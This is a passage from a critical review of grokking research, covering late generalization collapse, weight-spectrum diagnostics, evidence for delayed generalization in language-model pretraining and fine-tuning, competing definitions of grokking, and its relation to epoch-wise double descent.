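Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, repeated the test on addition modulo 113, using a one-layer transformer the same size as Nanda and colleagues'. Average test accuracy was 97% in the grokking phase and 68% afterwards, again with perfect training accuracy. The 68% is still well above chance, which is below 1% on this task, although the abstract describes both networks as falling "back to chance".

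The transformer's rule for addition used three waves, with frequencies 6, 16 and 49. These accounted for about 28% of the embedding table's squared strength before grokking, 89% at the peak and 12% after the collapse. Yet the strongest of the three waves in the average logits was about seven times as large after the collapse as at the peak. Apparently, the rule still contributed to the answers, but something else in the network had grown enough to override it on many pairs. Computing the restricted loss, which keeps only the rule's waves, would test this, but Prakash and Martin don't report it.

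The rule's three frequencies made up about 89% of the squared strength of the inputs to attention at the peak and only 14% after the collapse. These figures, which come from the paper itself, don't support its argument that the inputs stayed tightly focused on those frequencies and that the fault must therefore lie elsewhere. The 98.5% it cites covers every frequency except the constant.

*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) describes an eight-layer GPT-2-style model that learned to combine pairs of invented facts. This model also generalized and then lost much of its test accuracy, this time with a weight decay of 0.001. That is weak evidence that weight decay can fail to prevent anti-grokking, because at the learning rate used, the decay would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by only about 14% over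 the run of 1.5 million steps.

### The heavy-tail exponent

Prakash and Martin look for signs of the collapse with WeightWatcher, Martin's open-source program for assessing a network from its weights, without training or test data. It examines the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure the strengths of the patterns that make up the matrix.

For a matrix with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, where $M$ is no larger than $N$, let $\lambda$ stand for a squared singular value divided by $N$. If the entries are independent random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, nearly all values of $\lambda$ lie below the edge given by the Marchenko–Pastur law:

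$$\lambda_+=\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{M/N}\right)^2$$

Trained layers usually have a tail of larger values. In this tail, the density of values falls roughly as a power of their size:

$$\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ describes how heavy the tail is. With $\alpha=4$, one value in 1,000 is more than ten times as large as the value where the tail starts, compared with one in ten for $\alpha=2$ and about one in three for $\alpha=1.5$. A low exponent therefore means very strong patterns are common.

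The program is based on a theory called heavy-tailed self-regularization. According to the theory, a layer with an exponent above 5 or 6 is close to random, while a layer with an exponent between 2 and about 6 has learned useful structure. An exponent of 2 is ideal, and anything lower is a sign of overfitting.

| Network and measure | Before grokking | Peak test accuracy | After collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
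| Digits, average exponent | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Addition, average exponent | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Digits, outliers in first layer after shuffling | 0 | 0 (1 in the 2025 paper) | 7.5 |
| Addition, average outliers per matrix after shuffling | 0 | 0 | 4.88 |

On digits, the exponent fell throughout training and ended well below 2, as the theory predicts for overfitting. But it was still 2.9 when test accuracy was highest. Prakash and Martin suggest that the small dataset slowed the fall in the layers' exponents, and that damage began before they reached 2.

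On addition, the exponent was almost exactly 2 at the peak but then rose instead of falling. It ended close to its value before grokking, so on this task it can't distinguish a network that has lost the rule from one that hasn't yet learned it. Prakash and Martin claimed in 2025 that the exponent alone could separate all three phases, but in the second paper they treat it as a secondary signal and say that outlying singular values distort the fit.

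The fitted exponent also depends heavily on where the tail is taken to start, and each of the digit network's two hidden layers has only 200 singular values to fit. The first layer's average exponent after the collapse was 0.9, which is hard to interpret because a power-law tail with no upper limit needs an exponent above 1.

### Outliers that survive shuffling

The main signal in the later papers is simpler. The program shuffles all the entries of a weight matrix, which keeps the numbers but destroys any arrangement training produced. The shuffled matrix's values of $\lambda$ should follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Prakash and Martin call any values that still lie well above the law's upper edge correlation traps.

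Shuffling removes the correlations between entries, so such an outlier has to come from the sizes of the weights. A single huge weight is enough, because an entry of size $a$ makes the largest $\lambda$ at least $a^2/N$ however the entries are arranged. In the 200 × 200 layer the edge is $4\sigma^2$, so one weight more than about 28 times the typical size guarantees an outlier. Several moderately large weights can have the same effect. After the collapse, the digit network's first layer contained weights as extreme as −14.8, far outside the range at the network's peak.

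These outliers appeared in all eight of the transformer's weight matrices after the collapse and in none before it. They are a more consistent marker than the exponent, but their number doesn't closely match the loss in test accuracy. The digit network's second layer ended with one outlier both with and without weight decay, although test accuracy fell to about 50% in one case and barely changed in the other.

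When Prakash and Martin replaced the outliers one at a time with random vectors, test accuracy mostly fell further or hardly changed, so the outliers do not simply cause the collapse. Some of them seem to carry information the network still needs. In the digit network, however, replacing an outlier in the first layer weakened a strong tendency to answer "5". Removed outliers usually came back when training continued.

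Prakash and Martin think the digit network had begun to memorize typical training images. The strongest pattern in its first layer looked like noise before grokking, a smooth ring at the peak, and an 8 after the collapse. The collapsed network also answered "5" to almost any random-noise image with the same average brightness and contrast as the digits, so they conclude that it had started relying on overall brightness instead of shape. But they show this test only for the collapsed network, and one that hadn't collapsed might also give a single answer to all noise. It is also unclear why memorization would begin so late, since the network had classified every training image correctly for most of the run.

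### What the other measures showed

On digits, the team compared its signals with the weight norm and three measures that Golechha had proposed for following grokking:

- **Weight norm.** Without weight decay, it rose throughout the run, both while test accuracy improved and while it fell. Since networks can also generalize while their norm grows, as *When Data Falls Short* (2025) again reports for modular arithmetic, a rising norm is not a warning in itself.
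- **Activation sparsity.** This is the share of neuron outputs below a chosen threshold. It dipped slightly around peak accuracy and then resumed its rise. The same dip appeared with weight decay, where no serious collapse followed.
- **Absolute weight entropy.** This measures the spread of weight sizes. Golechha had linked a sharp fall to generalization, but here it also fell sharply during the collapse.
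- **Local circuit complexity.** This is how much the outputs change when 10% of the weights are set to zero. Low values are supposed to indicate a stable solution that generalizes, but it stayed low while test accuracy fell.

The case against the weight norm as a sign of collapse is weaker than it looks, because the norm did rise during the collapse in another digit experiment, which had the weights on a different scale. It averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 during grokking and 27.6 during the collapse, though it marked the collapse less cleanly than the outliers did. The comparison also left out measures such as compressed size, which might have done better.

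In all three experiments, the collapse was visible in ordinary test data, where the loss reached a minimum and then rose. A diagnostic based on weights is mainly useful when nobody has suitable test data, for instance when judging a published model whose training history is unknown. Prakash and Martin applied theirs to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI, and found many layers with outliers and exponents below 2. They didn't check whether those layers harm performance. Either these models are overfitted or the thresholds don't apply to them, and the weights alone aren't enough to tell which.

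### Losses that recover

Grokked networks can also lose accuracy suddenly and regain it, as in the loss spikes called slingshots. Rounding errors in the softmax trigger many of these spikes, but they can't explain the collapse on digits, because that network used squared-error loss and 64-bit numbers. The collapse was also gradual, over millions of steps, and test accuracy had not recovered when the run ended.

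| Kind of loss | Conditions | Does accuracy return? | What prevents or reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-grokking on digits | AdamW, no weight decay, very long training | Not within ten million steps | Weight decay of 0.01 |
| Loss spikes from rounding | Adam or AdamW, cross-entropy in 32-bit numbers | Often | Computing the loss in 64-bit numbers, or a corrected gradient |
| Drops under simplified Muon | One round of equalizing the updates | Usually | The standard five rounds |
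| Ungrokking | Further training on too small a dataset | No | Enough training data |

Weight decay largely prevented the slow collapse on digits, but its strength makes little difference to ungrokking. Bertolotti and Cazzola report that slingshots disappear with weight decay, though Barron and colleagues still saw spikes when they used it.

It isn't known whether the slow collapse needs an adaptive optimizer. Adam can still take sizeable steps when the training error is almost zero, and over millions of steps these could push a few weights to extreme values. That would fit the outliers, but Prakash and Martin did not repeat the digit run with plain gradient descent, which would be the obvious test.

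### How far to trust the result

The basic observation is credible, since it requires only an accuracy curve and appeared on three very different tasks. It is less clear how common anti-grokking is. The settings listed for the digit network include a single random seed, 0. The exponent table refers to "various seeds" without a number, and the third paper reports the same phases for an unstated number of other seeds. The ±11 percentage points on the transformer's 68% are variation between moments in training, not between runs. The transformer's listed settings also omit its weight decay, which matters because Varma and colleagues trained similar networks with weight decay for millions of epochs without seeing this collapse.

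All three papers are by Prakash and Martin, one of whom wrote the program and helped develop the theory. The first appeared at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, which also lists the third. Truong cites the collapse as a reason for caution but did not rerun the experiment. The nearest independent evidence comes from *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, in which the fastest AdamW runs failed. Those runs used a different task and much shorter training, so they show that grokked networks can fail but do not show that this particular collapse is general.

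The theory of the exponent has less support than the collapse itself. Prakash and Martin call the theory phenomenological, meaning it rests largely on observed regularities, and acknowledge that some very good models have layers with exponents far above 2, for reasons not yet understood. In their experiments, the predicted value of 2 coincided with peak accuracy on one of two tasks, and the exponent moved in opposite directions on the two tasks when the networks collapsed. It's better to treat a low exponent as a reason to test a network than as proof of overfitting.

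### When to stop training

Stopping a run as soon as test accuracy is high avoids any later collapse, but it doesn't show whether the solution is stable. The digit network would have counted as a success after one million steps and as a failure after ten million. Researchers who report grokking should therefore say how long the high accuracy lasted, especially if they trained without weight decay. Saving copies during training lets them continue a run without losing its best network, but they should choose among the copies using data that isn't in the final test.

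Stopping early also affects what researchers find inside the network. Someone who examined it at the moment of grokking would conclude that its solution was more complicated than it eventually became. Truong found that in small networks learning modular arithmetic, the effective rank of the embeddings at grokking was three to five times its final value. In one setting it fell from about 48 to 12 with further training. In transformers the difference was smaller, about 1.3 to 1.5 times. Adding layer normalization to a transformer delayed the simplification, cutting the share of it already complete at grokking from 87% to 25%.

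A plateau in effective rank may not last. In some of Truong's networks, the effective rank levelled off after grokking, then fell a second time much later, as the weight norm roughly doubled.

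## Does grokking happen when language models are trained?

Networks that grok usually train on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. Large language models learn mostly through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text and see most of that text only once or a few times. Their training loss never comes close to zero, because nobody can predict ordinary text exactly. They also acquire thousands of skills at different times, so an average over all of them can hide a delay in learning one. Developers train a model on text but judge it on benchmarks, so there is no natural test set.

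There are therefore three separate claims to consider. A single skill might generalize long after the model has fitted the examples that teach it. All of the model's skills might generalize late in this way at the same time. Training for longer might also be useful whether or not grokking occurs.

### Ten checkpoints of OLMoE

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each of its layers contains many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. OLMoE's developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during pretraining. The researchers used ten evenly spaced checkpoints and 10,000 pretraining samples from each of four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry.

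They count sample $i$ as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its loss always satisfies

$$\ell_i(t)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad|\ell_i(t)-\ell_i(T)|\le\delta$$

Here $T$ is the final checkpoint and $\delta$ is 0.05. The team chose $\varepsilon$ separately for each domain, so that 20 to 25% of the samples qualified before the end of training.

This is a weak test of memorization. Li and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ from 1.5 to 2.0 for the chemistry samples. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, which is far too low for it to reproduce the text. They also acknowledge that the loss on a sample can settle before the model has trained on it. In that case, the low loss is a form of generalization.

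Raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so the team fine-tuned each one before testing it on benchmarks. They used LoRA, which trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They also removed the 10% of test questions that the model was most likely to have seen. They counted a question as learned from the point after which the model got it wrong at most once.

Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after many samples had reached a stable low loss. Mathematics and code required many more such samples than commonsense and chemistry. Li and colleagues found that different groups of data grokked at different times, which they call "local grokking". They did not find the whole model grokking at once, and they say this cannot be found in language-model pretraining.

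The researchers grouped the training samples by when their loss levelled off and the test questions by when the model's answers settled. They then paired each training group with one test group by similarity of content. In the four mathematics pairs they plot, test accuracy jumped after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for samples whose loss levelled off later.

These curves would look much the same if the paired groups were unrelated. The selection rules guarantee that each training group has a flat loss after its date and that each test group becomes accurate at its own date. Only the order of the two dates depends on the data. The paper reports no comparison with randomly matched groups.

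The timing is also coarse. The times given for the groups, such as 125,000, 245,000, 490,000 and 615,000 steps, suggest that the checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart. A measured delay of one checkpoint could therefore be anything from almost nothing to nearly 240,000 steps.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two further objections to the study. Its tests came after fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern. It also defines grokking by training loss, without a validation set drawn from the same task.

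### Routes through the experts

Li and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model after the loss had settled. In each layer, they ranked the experts by how much weight the router gave them for a sample, and kept the top experts that together made up 70% of the total weight. Listing these experts layer by layer gives the sample's pathway. The distance between two pathways is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For example, the pathways 3,1,5–2,4 and 3,1,6–2,4 are one substitution apart.

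Early in training, most samples took nearly the same route through the model. The routes then diverged as the model learned individual samples, and the routes of samples from the same domain converged again after their loss had settled. The early layers showed the most convergence, while in the last layer the routes moved further apart. The routes of mathematics samples and code samples did not steadily converge on each other, which suggests that related samples were coming to share computation.

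This is more informative than the paired curves, because the selection rules don't force the routes to converge. The result held when the team changed $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the 70% cut-off. But those checks concern only the routes, so they don't show whether the choice of threshold affects the delay before generalization.

The team proposes using the pathways to monitor generalization without benchmarks. The distance between pathways correlated with test accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, depending on the domain, while training loss correlated weakly or inconsistently. However, a rank correlation can take only certain values for a given number of points, and the reported values fit four to six checkpoints per domain. With so few points, almost anything that changes steadily during training, including the number of steps, would correlate strongly with accuracy.

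Li and colleagues saw the same trends in nanoMoE, another mixture-of-experts model, with 55 million parameters and trained on about 25 billion tokens of web text. In an ordinary model, every token passes through the same layers, so there are no routes to compare, and they leave that case to future work. They also derive a bound linking simpler routing to better generalization, but the derivation assumes a frozen router and experts in the lazy regime, so it doesn't describe a router that changes during training.

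### Grammar in the first 2,000 steps

Muckatira and colleagues built a closer equivalent of a training set and a test set. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and saved a copy every 100 steps. They tested each copy on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A copy gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

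For each pair, the team extracted the shortest phrase containing the error and the words needed to recognize it. A pair counted as exposed if either version of this phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. The delay is the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching 80% on the unexposed ones.

Six grammatical phenomena met the team's conditions, which included enough exposed pairs and a measurable rise in accuracy. In five of them, exposed pairs reached 80% first. The sixth showed no delay in any of three runs, and the team dropped it from the main analysis. To check that the delay didn't come from the sizes of the two groups, the team randomly divided the pairs 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. For all five, the real delay was significantly longer than the random ones in at least two of the three runs.

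This is better evidence of a delay than the OLMoE study provides, but it doesn't show that the model memorized first. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words sooner without storing any phrase. The random divisions don't rule this out. The team also counted phrases from all 2,000 steps, so an exposed pair may have become easy before its phrase appeared. The whole process happens early in training, while the model is still improving at everything, unlike the long plateau in modular arithmetic.

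The internal changes differ too. The team subtracted the model's final-layer activity on each ungrammatical sentence from its activity on the grammatical one. The effective rank of these differences rose as the model generalized, whereas the effective rank of the embeddings falls in networks that grok arithmetic. These results don't contradict each other, because they concern different parts of a model, but the rise doesn't support the idea that the model was simplifying a memorized solution.

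### Chaining facts and comparing them

Small transformers trained on invented facts provide much clearer evidence that a model can grok a single skill. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on basic facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and on facts that follow from two basic ones, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The model had to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

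The data covered 2,000 entities with 20 basic facts each. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which reuses this design, reports how these facts are split. The training set includes all 40,000 basic facts, but only 38,000 of them can be part of its derived facts. The other 2,000 are used to test whether the model can apply the rule to facts it did not combine in training.

In the main run, the training set had 7.2 derived facts for every basic fact that could be combined. Training accuracy passed 99% at around step 14,000. Until then, accuracy on unseen derived facts had never been above 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, or roughly 700,000. With 512 examples per step, this is more than 1,100 passes through the training data, so the result is weak evidence about a model that sees most of its text once.

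The ratio of derived to basic facts controlled the delay. With 18 derived facts per basic fact, accuracy on unseen derived facts reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data. Changing the number of entities at a fixed ratio made no such difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the training data matters rather than its size, and present this as a correction to theories based on a critical dataset size.

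The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the ratio in this design is another way of stating the data fraction, which also controls the delay in modular arithmetic. Each usable basic fact can start about 19 derived facts, since the entity it leads to has 20 facts of its own, 95% of them usable. A ratio of 7.2 therefore puts about 38% of the derivable facts in the training set, and a ratio of 18 puts in about 95%. Adding entities enlarges the task along with the dataset, so it doesn't test what happens when the same task has more data.

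Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to circuit efficiency. A memorizing circuit must store every basic and derived fact in the training set. With 7.2 derived facts per usable basic fact, that means storing 8.2 facts for each usable basic fact. A generalizing circuit must store at most two copies of each basic fact, whatever the ratio. More derived facts therefore favour the generalizing circuit, while more entities increase the storage needed by both circuits equally. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay, as expected under this explanation.

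The model needs two copies of a fact because it does the first and second lookups in different layers, which also explains where the rule fails. The team identified the parts of the model that matter by replacing the activity at one position with the activity from a slightly different input and checking whether the answer changed. In the grokked model, the lower layers look up Barack's wife, and the upper layers then look up Michelle's year of birth. The second lookup formed gradually during grokking. The 2,000 separate facts were never used in a second lookup during training, so nothing led the model to store them in its upper layers. Its accuracy on chains of these facts was still zero after two million training steps.

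The model handled comparisons differently. To determine which of two entities was older, for example, it learned to look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers. This requires only one copy of each fact, so the model could also compare entities using facts that it had never had to combine.

The team tested the explanation by making the first four layers share their weights with the last four, so that a fact stored in one half was available in the other. The model then learned to chain unfamiliar facts too, though much more slowly than familiar ones. This strongly supports the explanation because changing the suspected cause removed the failure. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is abstract. Each entity normally had its own token, and when they gave entities two-part names that shared tokens, the model took longer to generalize.

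### Rules of sentence structure

Models can also learn grammatical rules late, after many passes through the data. To turn "The dog that has barked can sleep" into a question, a speaker moves "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary instead would start with "Has". On simpler sentences, the two rules give the same result, so both can fit the training data.

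Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers on two tasks of this kind, forming questions and changing tenses, and on a third that involved matching brackets. They used 100,000 training sentences for each language task and trained for 300,000 steps, with ten random starts for each model depth. Accuracy on new sentences like those in training soon levelled off, but accuracy on sentences that separate the two rules kept rising long afterwards. On the two language tasks, the latter averaged less than 50% when earlier researchers would have stopped training, and around 80% at the end.

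Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. It happened most often in models of intermediate depth, while very shallow and very deep ones usually failed. The weight norm grew at every depth, so it did not predict which models would succeed. A better predictor was how closely a model's internal computation could be approximated by a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences.

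The delay here is between generalizing to one kind of unseen sentence and generalizing to another. When accuracy levelled off on the familiar kind, the models could already handle new examples of it, so they had not merely memorized the training set. The question task also scored only the first word of the answer, which shows which auxiliary the model moved but not whether it could form the whole question. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) likewise distinguishes structural from classic grokking, and it attributes the rule the models learn late to the training data, whereas earlier work attributed it to the model's architecture.

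Murty and colleagues describe the change as a gradual shift from memorization to generalization, which suggests that one solution replaces another. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found something different in a similar case, when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on ordinary examples by checking whether the sentences share many words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off early, but accuracy on some of these harder cases rose much later.

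If a generalizing circuit had replaced a separate heuristic one, the two should use different parts of the network. The team searched for small sets of attention heads that could reproduce BERT's performance on ordinary examples. They repeated the search 12 times at each of two sizes, and nine heads appeared in every set, including sets that failed on the harder cases. The same nine were already present just before BERT began to generalize. At least four of them attend to words that occur in both sentences, as the shortcut requires.

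Removing these heads made BERT worse on the harder cases:

| Heads removed | Ordinary examples | Subject and object swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One of the nine | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three of the nine | 80.4% | 3.6% |

As BERT generalized, the number of components needed to match its accuracy on the harder cases also rose, but in Merrill and colleagues' parity networks the number of neurons in use fell sharply. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT keeps its simple heuristics and adds heads that build on them. The removals make this convincing for BERT. RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave broadly similar results, but they warn against applying the conclusion to models with 7 billion parameters or more. They didn't examine Murty and colleagues' networks, which had no pretraining to supply the heuristics. Their result shows that a late gain can occur without competing circuits, though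 others may still involve them.

### Fine-tuning with rewards

Some researchers also use the word "grokking" for reinforcement learning in which a pretrained language model earns rewards for solving problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of generated coding problems sorted into families, and claims the first demonstration that a large language model can grok during this kind of fine-tuning. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of why performance can stay flat for a long time and then jump when a model trains on problems whose answers a program can check.

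Grokking would require the model to earn high rewards on its training problems long before it could solve unseen ones. A plateau followed by a jump in reward doesn't establish this, because the reward measures success on the training problems, and while it stays low the model is failing on those too. Without a delay between solving the training problems and solving unseen ones, a sudden rise in reward shows that the model has discovered how to solve the training problems, which needs a different explanation. The reinforcement learning experiments involve much larger models than the experiments with invented facts, but they provide weaker evidence of grokking.

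### Whether to train for longer

Murty and colleagues' results give a good reason not to end a training run just because accuracy on familiar examples has levelled off. Earlier researchers had concluded that transformers could not learn these rules, partly because they stopped training too soon. Developers can instead test on examples where the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that knowing when a skill has begun to generalize could also help developers decide when to change the mixture of data between stages of pretraining.

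Murty and colleagues also point out that longer training helps language models at web scale. But longer training usually means training on more text, and improvement from new text is ordinary learning. It doesn't show that repeating the same data would produce a late jump in generalization.

Wang and colleagues make the strongest case for continuing to train after a model has fit its data. On a harder comparison task, a transformer trained far beyond that point reached 99.3% accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models at the time, were given the facts in their prompts and scored at most 37.3%, where guessing would give 33.3%. The conditions were unequal, because the small transformer had trained on 563,000 facts made for this one task, while the larger models had to search through thousands of facts in their prompts. The result also isn't evidence about how current models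 would perform.

It is harder to judge whether waiting for grokking is worth the energy. In *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2026) measured accuracy per unit of energy in small networks trained on digits and modular addition. They report that this ratio kept falling smoothly even when the networks grokked. This is puzzling because the ratio is the average of training and test accuracy divided by all the energy used so far. A sharp rise in accuracy late in a run should increase it, since a few more epochs add very little to the total energy.

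Better training data can remove the delay. Wang and colleagues trained a model on data with 18 derived facts per basic fact, and it generalized within 25,000 steps.

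## What counts as grokking, and how it differs from double descent

Researchers define "grokking" differently, so they group different cases under it. Those studying language models have used the word for generalization long after memorization, for delays between success on one kind of test sentence and success on another, and for sudden jumps in reward. Other researchers have used it for a change in a network's internal algorithm or for almost any late improvement.

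### Strict and loose definitions

*From Approximation to Emergence* gives a strict definition. Training accuracy has to be close to perfect at some step $t_{\text{train}}$, and test accuracy has to become close to perfect only at a much later step $t_{\text{test}}$:

$$1\ll t_{\text{train}}\ll t_{\text{test}}$$

The symbol $\ll$ means "much less than", so this definition, like Amir's, sets no minimum delay. But it excludes runs in which test accuracy improves gradually alongside training accuracy.

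Many reported cases meet one definition of grokking and fail another. Linear regression can have a long delay without changing its algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' transformers learned their wave-based algorithm without a delay when they trained on 60% or more of the pairs. A sudden jump in reward can happen without a delay between training and test performance. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with 200 handwritten digits, test accuracy improved late but ended at about 75%, which is not close to perfect.

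Vedantam and colleagues define generalization time as the first step after which test accuracy never falls below $1-\epsilon$ times its best value in the same run. With $\epsilon=0.05$, a network that peaks at 75% generalizes once its accuracy stays above about 71%. Under this definition, Prakash and Martin's addition transformer, which averaged 97% and later fell to 68%, would never count as having generalized. It would count under a definition that requires only that accuracy pass 90% once.

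In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) add a requirement about what happens inside the network. They divide it into an encoder, which turns each input into an internal representation, and a readout, the final layer, which turns the representation into logits. To judge the representation separately from the readout, they train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on it. They also calculate the representation's critical dimension, which is lower for better representations. This is roughly the smallest number of dimensions to which they can randomly reduce the representation and still separate the classes.

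When Chou and colleagues repeated *Omnigrok*'s experiment with 1,000 digits, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose before test accuracy improved, so the representation was getting worse during the delay. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared. They call the 1,000-digit case spurious grokking, although the delay was real. They also object that the network reached only about 80% accuracy, while a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, can reach nearly 98%. That comparison is probably unfair, because 98% is typical of training on all 60,000 images.

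### How measurement changes the delay

Suppose the training loss after $t$ steps is $e^{-t/100}$ and the test loss is $e^{-t/1000}$. Both start at 1 and fall smoothly. If the experimenter considers the task learned once the loss is at or below a cut-off, the delay depends on that cut-off:

| Cut-off | Training loss reaches it | Test loss reaches it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Step 70 | Step 694 | 624 steps |
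| 0.1 | Step 231 | Step 2,303 | 2,072 steps |

In their maps of learning phases, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues counted a run as grokking only if the delay was at least 1,000 steps. By that rule, this run groks with a cut-off of 0.1 but not with 0.5, although the loss curves are the same. The ratio of test time to training time is a steadier measure here than the difference, because it is about ten in both rows. Regression experiments need such a cut-off to turn errors into accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends also reporting continuous quantities, such as cross-entropy.

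A logarithmic time axis makes the improvement look more sudden than a linear one does, though both show the long delay. Power and colleagues plotted their division run on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. If the axis starts at step 1, the rise in test accuracy between steps 100,000 and one million fills a sixth of the plot. On a linear axis, the same rise would fill 90% of the plot and look gradual, while memorization would fit into the first 0.1%.

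Whether one plots accuracy or loss also matters. During that run's long plateau, accuracy barely changes while the loss gets worse.

The choice of test data can also create a delay. Power and colleagues split one table at random into training and test sets, but Murty and colleagues tested their models on sentences of a different kind from most of those in training. Vedantam and colleagues tested linear classifiers both on data like the training data and on data from a different distribution. A slightly misplaced decision boundary misclassifies few ordinary points but many points close to it, so a test set full of points near the boundary can show a long delay that would not appear on an ordinary test set. Delayed robustness to adversarial examples is an extreme case of this.

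### Reading a network too early

Researchers who look inside a network also have to choose when to do it, because solutions that look equally complex at the moment of grokking can differ greatly later. Truong's July 2026 audit found that embeddings keep simplifying after grokking. The audit trained two-layer networks on arithmetic modulo 59 and held their weight norms at different levels. At two of these levels, the embeddings had almost the same effective rank, 46 and 48, when the networks grokked addition. After much longer training, the rank was still about 42 at the lower norm but had fallen to about 12 at the higher one. The networks at the lower norm also levelled off at around 99% test accuracy and never reached 100%.

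Truong dates grokking to the first step with a median test accuracy of at least 90%, and simplification to the later step at which the effective rank has completed 90% of its remaining fall. The median gap between the two was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks took to grok. Truong says Yunis and colleagues had reported that the two events coincide. Like grokking delays, the gap depends on the tolerance. When Truong varied how close the rank had to be to its final value, the gap ranged from 0.65 to 1.46 times the time to grok.

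The early reading was also too high when Truong left the norm free, used parity as the task, or measured rank in two other ways. Truong withdrew a claim that larger norms go with later simplification. With four or five norm levels per task, the rank correlations were 0.95 for addition and 0.40 for multiplication, but they fell to 0.29 and 0.18 with more levels. The audit shows that measuring too early is a risk, but it names no published study that reached a false conclusion that way.

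### Epoch-wise double descent

Test loss in the division run rises and then falls, which resembles a pattern that Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found in ordinary deep learning tasks (*Deep Double Descent*, 2019). As a model gets larger, its test performance can get worse and then improve again. The same can happen as training continues. In this case, called epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again within one run.

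Nakkiran and colleagues link the two through effective model complexity, roughly the number of examples that a training procedure can fit. Larger models and longer training both increase this number. They expect that test error can rise when it is close to the size of the training set. The U-shaped test loss in *Omnigrok* doesn't conflict with double descent, because Liu and colleagues plotted it against weight norm instead of model size.

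Researchers usually produce epoch-wise double descent by giving some training images false labels. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) describes convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% false labels for 4,000 epochs. Only networks wide enough to fit the training data showed the pattern. In Chou and colleagues' experiment, the pattern disappeared without the false labels. But *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022) reports faint peaks even without false labels, so false labels strengthen the effect but may not be necessary for it.

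Power and colleagues describe a double descent of the test loss in their division run. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) repeats the run and plots it in three ways to compare grokking with double descent. The plot of accuracy shows ordinary grokking, the plot of log accuracy shows a small early rise and fall, and the plot of loss shows a clear double descent.

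Accuracy rises slightly early on because the network quickly learns that zero divided by anything is zero. These questions make up one in 97 of the table, so answering them all correctly and guessing the rest raises accuracy from about 1% to about 2%, which is too small a change to see on a scale from 0 to 100%. Accuracy on the other questions then falls below chance, probably because each answer occurs only once for any other dividend. If the training set contains 5/2 = 51 modulo 97, no unseen division of 5 can equal 51. A network that has only learned to associate 5 with the answers it has seen will therefore answer wrongly.

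### Patterns learned at different speeds

Davies and colleagues argue that grokking and double descent are the same phenomenon. In their model, a network learns several patterns, and pattern $i$ gives the right answer on a training example with probability

$$p_i(t)=\frac{\gamma_i}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(t-b_i)}}$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the largest share of examples the pattern can classify correctly, $\alpha_i$ is how quickly the network learns the pattern, and $b_i$ is the time at which the network has half learned it. Training accuracy is the probability that at least one pattern classifies an example correctly, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. Each pattern also has a fixed accuracy on new examples, $g_i$.

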